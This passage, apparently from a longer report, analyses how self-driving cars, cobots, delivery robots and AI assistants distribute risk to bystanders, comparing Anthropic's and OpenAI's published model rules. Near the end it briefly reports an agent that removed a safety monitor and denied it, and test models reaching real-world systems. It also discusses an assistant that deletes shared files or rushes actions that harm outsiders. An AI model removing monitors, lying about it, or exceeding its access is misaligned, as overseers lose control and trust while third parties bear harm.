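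In this planner, a person's "perspective" covers what she can see and how badly a collision would hurt her, but not her attitude to risk. The planner multiplies severity by probability for everyone, so a nervous cyclist and a fearless one with the same view of the car get the same estimate. In effect, it treats every road user as risk neutral. The collective version also gives each person's risk the same weight, so it is closer to the Munich planner's total-risk term than to its inequality term.

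Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the Munich planner doesn't account for differences between road users in information or in severity of harm. This criticism seems fair about information but not about severity, because the planner's harm estimates already depend on each party's mass and on whether they are inside a vehicle.

Taking account of what other road users knew sometimes gave them more room and sometimes less. At a merging point, the car slowed down and joined behind two vehicles when their drivers would have found its movements hard to predict. When they could predict its movements well, it accelerated into a narrow gap between them. That is sensible if everyone does know what the car will do. But a cyclist who keeps looking over her shoulder might get less room than one who doesn't, just as a rule of deferring to bystanders' risk tolerance would give less room to those who accept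 more risk.

The planner also depends on information that a real car would have to guess. Models of what other road users expect a car to do are at an early stage, so the team set three levels of uncertainty by hand. As in the Munich test, the other vehicles didn't react to the car.

### Sharing risk over a whole route

Both planners divide risk among whoever is nearby over the next two seconds, and neither keeps a record of who bore the risk last time. Suppose a fleet's navigation software sends 100,000 cars a year past a bench where a retired man spends his afternoons, and each car has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing him. Each pass is well within the limit that kept the car behind the scooter. Over a year, though, his risk of being killed is about 1 in 1,000. Britain's safety regulator considers work-related risks to the public intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year.

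If the software divided the traffic among ten similar streets, each with one such resident, nobody's yearly risk would exceed 1 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths would be the same, so someone who cares only about the total would have no reason to change the routes. An ex ante contractualist would have a strong reason to change them, because the largest complaint would shrink to a tenth. If a bypass with no pedestrians were available, it would be better than using one street or ten. But a planner that compares paths for the next two seconds can't find these solutions. The operator would have to add up risks by place and person, and regulators could require this.

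## Robots and software agents among people who did not choose them

A self-driving car on a public road must follow traffic law, though that law can leave some choices open. A robot on a pavement has fewer rules about how to treat the people around it, and a software assistant with access to a company's files may have no written rules about this.

### Robots that may touch people

*Collaborative robots*, or cobots, usually work without a safety fence, so they may hit or trap somebody who reaches into their workspace. Engineers accept that this will sometimes happen and limit how hard the contact can be. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for cobots, sets the limit at the onset of pain and permits no injuries, even slight ones, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. The Robot Report notes that a 2025 revision of ISO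 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added requirements from that specification. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that the new standard limits both pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters most for broad surfaces. The standard also distinguishes between a robot clamping a hand and a robot pushing an arm that can move away.

Some of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from an experiment at the University of Mainz for DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. They held each volunteer still and applied pressure to 29 points on the body. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how the volunteers pressed a button when they reached their pain threshold. Standards bodies can then derive a limit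 from the spread of these thresholds.

The experiment covered only some of the ways a cobot might harm someone. Its pressure limits apply when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps a person. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, distinguished values verified in volunteer studies from unverified values taken from the literature. Impacts to the head and neck were ruled out.

A pain threshold, the pressure at which contact starts to hurt, differs from a risk tolerance. Two people with the same threshold might disagree about how often they would let a robot bump into them. The limit also caps only the severity of each contact, so a cobot that nudged the same person fifty times a day, always just below the limit, would comply.

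Somebody must still decide how many of the volunteers the limit should protect. In an invented example, volunteers first feel pain at an average force of 200, with a standard deviation of 50, and a more sensitive group averages 150 with the same spread.

| Volunteers who would feel pain at the limit | Force limit | Sensitive group who would feel pain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 84% |
| 25% | 166 | 63% |
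| 5% | 118 | 26% |

To bring the last figure down to 5%, the limit would have to fall to about 68. That would cost the robot's owner time. If we treat the part of the body as a spring of stiffness k, and the colliding parts have an effective mass μ and a relative speed v, the collision turns energy of ½μv² into spring energy of F²/2k. The greatest force is therefore

F = v√(μk),

so the permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force. A robot that obeyed a limit of 68 would have to move at about 58% of the speed that a limit of 118 allows.

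The volunteers don't represent everyone, since none was a child, older than 66, or ill. A patient with nerve damage may feel nothing while a clamp injures her, and one who takes blood thinners may bruise badly from a squeeze that a metal worker would hardly notice. For such people, the onset of pain isn't a reliable warning of injury. The volunteers also knew the pressure was coming and had agreed to it, unlike a visitor walking past a cobot.

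ISO (2025) seems to recognise part of this problem, since its standard excludes settings where the public or non-working adults have access. A hospital or shop that borrowed the factory limits would nominally follow a public standard, but it would be relying on figures based on the bodies of healthy, working-age adults. A better limit for a children's ward would start from whoever is most easily hurt there, and the hospital would have to accept a slower robot.

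### A delivery robot at the kerb

The person who benefits from a pavement robot is often somewhere else. Suppose a robot delivering a customer's lunch meets a queue at a bus stop. If it goes through the queue, it has a 2% chance of bumping someone, which is a harm of 100. If it goes round, the delay is a harm of 6.

Engineers could make the robot's caution adjustable by using *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst share q of the possible outcomes. When q is 100%, this is the ordinary average, and as q falls, the robot gives more weight to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk is a coherent risk measure, like those that Majumdar and colleagues fitted to drivers. In effect, it multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by up to 1/q.

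| Share of worst outcomes considered, q | Cost of going through the queue | Cost of going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 6 | Through |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | Through |
| 20% | 10 | 6 | Round |
| 5% | 40 | 6 | Round |

If the customer controls this setting, one who wants food quickly will choose a high q. If the operator controls it, every pedestrian gets the same treatment whoever the customer is, which is fairer, but the operator also profits from quick deliveries. The people in the queue have the strongest interest in a low q but can't change the setting. A town could reasonably fix the highest q it will accept near people and let customers choose only lower values.

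Even a very cautious setting won't help with a harm that the planner leaves out. Suppose the robot stops at a kerb ramp because it can't predict where a wheelchair user coming off the road will go. If its costs include only collisions that it might cause, stopping has a cost of zero at every value of q. But she can't get onto the pavement, and a car may be coming. To treat her properly, the robot has to count the danger it leaves her in and back away from the ramp. Drivers learn to keep junctions clear, and the robot's designers would have to write a similar rule for ramps.

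The wheelchair user can at least see the robot and shout at it, and a passer-by can drag it out of the way. People endangered by a software agent may not find out until after the harm has occurred.

### An assistant told to "move fast"

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to clear a backlog before lunch and to "move fast". The assistant has access to the company's shared drive, its customer mailing list and an investment account. It could use any of these to save the employee time by putting other people at risk.

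| Task | Quick method | Who else may lose | Slower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free up storage | Delete old shared files | A colleague who still needs one | Move them to a folder where anyone can recover them |
| Tell customers about a price change | Email all 10,000 at once | Customers who act on a mistake in the message | Email 100 and wait for replies |
| Sell a holding of shares | Sell it all in a thin market | Others who have to sell that morning | Sell in small lots |

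When an employee tells an assistant to "move fast," it can infer that his time is valuable this morning. It can't infer how he feels about risk, still less how much of other people's work he thinks he is entitled to risk. An assistant that took the instruction as a sign of a general willingness to take risks would make the same mistake as a self-driving car that treated its owner's indifference to cyclists as an attitude to risk.

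Britain can estimate its road deaths per mile, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a file that looks abandoned turns out to matter. Suppose asking the file's owner would cost the employee 5 in lost time, and losing the file would cost the owner 2,000. A risk-neutral person who counted that loss in full would delete the file without asking if the chance that the owner needs it were below 0.25%. Someone who squares her probabilities would do so only below about 0.125%. The difference in attitude changes the threshold by a factor of two, but sensible guesses at the probability might range from 0.01% to 1%, a factor of a hundred. In cases like this, not knowing the odds may matter more than whose attitude to risk governs.

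People also disagree about what counts as harm when an assistant trades shares, whereas with cars they can at least agree that a broken leg is bad. Suppose shares trade at £10, and each thousand that the assistant sells pushes the price down by 1%. If it sells 10,000 at once, the price falls steadily to £9, and the employee receives about £95,000 for £100,000 worth of shares. A saver who has to sell 2,000 shares just afterwards gets roughly £2,000 less than she would have an hour earlier. Has the assistant harmed her? An economist might answer that whoever bought her shares gained what she lost, and that anyone who sells in a market takes this chance. The saver might answer that the assistant's rushed sale cost her £2,000.

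The colleague whose file disappears also doesn't know she is exposed. A cyclist who hears a car behind her can pull over, but the colleague, who could easily have copied the file elsewhere, didn't know that an assistant would be tidying the drive. Aaron James requires that people have a suitable opportunity to control their exposure to risk. The assistant could easily meet this requirement by posting a notice in the folder a week before it deletes anything.

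Unlike a car passing a cyclist, a software agent can often undo an action or try it on a small scale first. If an email to 10,000 customers has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that costs each reader 5, the expected loss is 500. If the assistant sends it to 100 customers first and somebody is sure to spot any mistake, the expected loss falls to 5. When such a precaution takes almost no effort, a bold employee and a cautious colleague should both want it, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whose attitude to risk to follow. Selling shares is harder, because selling in small lots takes time and a sale can't be reversed.

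### Anthropic's rules

The companies that make these assistants have published rules about when a user's wishes should give way to other people's interests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, uses "principals" to mean Anthropic, operators (mostly businesses that build products with Claude) and users. Claude should give weight to its principals' instructions and act on their behalf. It should also give weight to third parties' interests, without working for them. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent it.

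When principals' wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". This comparison fits the view that principals may choose freely within limits set by somebody else. Unlike a contractor, though, Claude has no written code to consult for a task such as tidying a shared drive, so it would have to work out some of the limits itself.

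Anthropic draws two distinctions that apply to the deleted file. It holds Claude to a higher standard for what Claude does on its own judgement than for what somebody explicitly requested. Its example is that a financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. Anthropic also generally treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that another person causes with Claude's help. Both distinctions favour caution here, because the employee asked for more storage space without mentioning his colleague's file, and Claude would have chosen the file and deleted it directly.

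Anthropic also lists considerations that affect how much a possible harm should count, including its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it would affect, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. The list covers many of the relevant factors discussed in earlier sections, but Anthropic gives no formula for combining them and asks Claude to make "a judgment call". The list doesn't settle whether Claude should multiply severity by probability, as a risk-neutral agent would, or give rare disasters extra weight. This leaves the choice of risk attitude to Claude, whose caution may depend on its training in ways that nobody intended, as Ouyang and colleagues found with older models.

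The general test also leans slightly towards action. Under it, Claude should avoid being morally responsible for actions whose risks *clearly* outweigh their benefits. British safety law requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a close case, the British rule favours the person at risk, while Anthropic's wording seems to favour going ahead. Anthropic's reason is that refusing to help also has downsides, and it doesn't want Claude to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. That reason is persuasive when the user is asking for information, but less so when the user would save ten minutes and a stranger would bear the risk.

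A bystander can influence Claude only indirectly. Suppose the colleague had left a note in the folder asking people not to delete anything. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should treat instructions in a document as information, not commands, which protects users from strangers who plant instructions in web pages and emails. The colleague's note is therefore evidence that somebody needs the files, but it doesn't give her a veto. Any sensible assistant would still leave the files alone, since the note makes it far more likely that deleting them would do harm.

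### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models take more consequential actions than they used to, and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise the rules: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, under which developers direct the model within boundaries OpenAI sets, and users direct it within whatever the developers allow. Two of the other values cover bystanders. Harm minimisation includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people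 affected.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's comparison of the old and new versions, reports that the principle about controlling and communicating side effects has moved from "root" level, where users can't override it, to "user" level, where they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but adds that, according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

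The move matters in principle because side effects often fall on people other than the user. A client can tell a builder to leave out the kitchen tiles but can't waive the fire wall that protects the neighbours. If the employee tells the assistant not to worry about side effects, he is waiving a protection that belongs partly to his colleague. Other rules limit what he can waive. Mowshowitz notes that the new version puts more emphasis on using root-level rules to stop models from exposing private information or breaking the law. An email that revealed every customer's address to all the others would probably break such a rule, while one that misstated a price might not. If the employee says only "move fast", he hasn't explicitly waived anything, so the default should still apply.

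In March, before the revision, OpenAI said it preferred a chain of command because training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean ruling on moral questions at a very broad level. This argument has the same weakness as the earlier one from liberal neutrality, since a company that lets a user's instructions prevail over a bystander's interests has also taken a moral position. The worry about concentrated power is a better reason for restraint, but it supports limits set by a public body at least as well as it supports deference to users.

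Under a new root-level rule that protects outsiders more firmly, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or test. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI reached real-world systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Published rules are also weaker evidence than behaviour. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and reports that a week earlier the company had described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The online version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also says that Claude may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz mainly criticises the new Spec because many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in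 hard cases. For example, an assistant that wouldn't delete a colleague's thesis might still be unsure whether to delete a file called "old_draft_2" that nobody has opened for eleven months.

### Care, and who pays when it fails

Human assistants are held to different standards. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that bodies such as the American Bar Association set rules for how lawyers treat their clients, while a personal assistant's duties come from the client or from negotiation between the two. They think the differences depend on the stakes, how voluntary the relationship is and how it affects people outside it. A software assistant may draft a contract, sell shares and tidy a folder in one morning, so one profession's standard won't suit everything it does. It would be more sensible to judge each task by how a careful person would do it.

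Learned Hand's formula is difficult to apply when the probabilities are missing. Under the formula, the assistant should ask before deleting the file if the expected loss is greater than the burden of asking, which is 5. With a loss of 2,000 and a probability anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, the expected loss is between 0.2 and 20, so the formula gives no clear answer. But if the burden of moving the file to a recoverable folder is only 0.1, the formula requires the move even at the lowest probability in that range. A court or regulator could therefore require recoverable deletion, small trial mailings and advance notice without first estimating how often assistants make mistakes, much as road rules set minimum passing distances.

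If the assistant skips such a precaution and the file is lost, the colleague may find that nobody accepts the blame. The employee can say he never asked for the deletion, and the developer can say the employee told its product to hurry. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the term *responsibility gap* for a harm for which no agent can be held accountable. The law already deals with a similar problem among people by generally making employers pay for harm that their employees carelessly do to outsiders at work, whatever instructions the employer gave.

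If the same idea were applied to software, the organisation using an assistant would be the first to answer to any outsider the assistant harmed. A customer who lost money because of the mistaken email could claim from the company without knowing which model wrote it or what the employee typed. The company could then try to recover the money from the developer if the assistant had ignored its published rules, but its claim would be much weaker if the records showed that an employee had switched off the rule about side effects. The arrangement might not help the saver in the thin market, who might never learn that an assistant had moved the price. Even if she did, a court might not regard her £2,000 as a loss that anyone has to repay.
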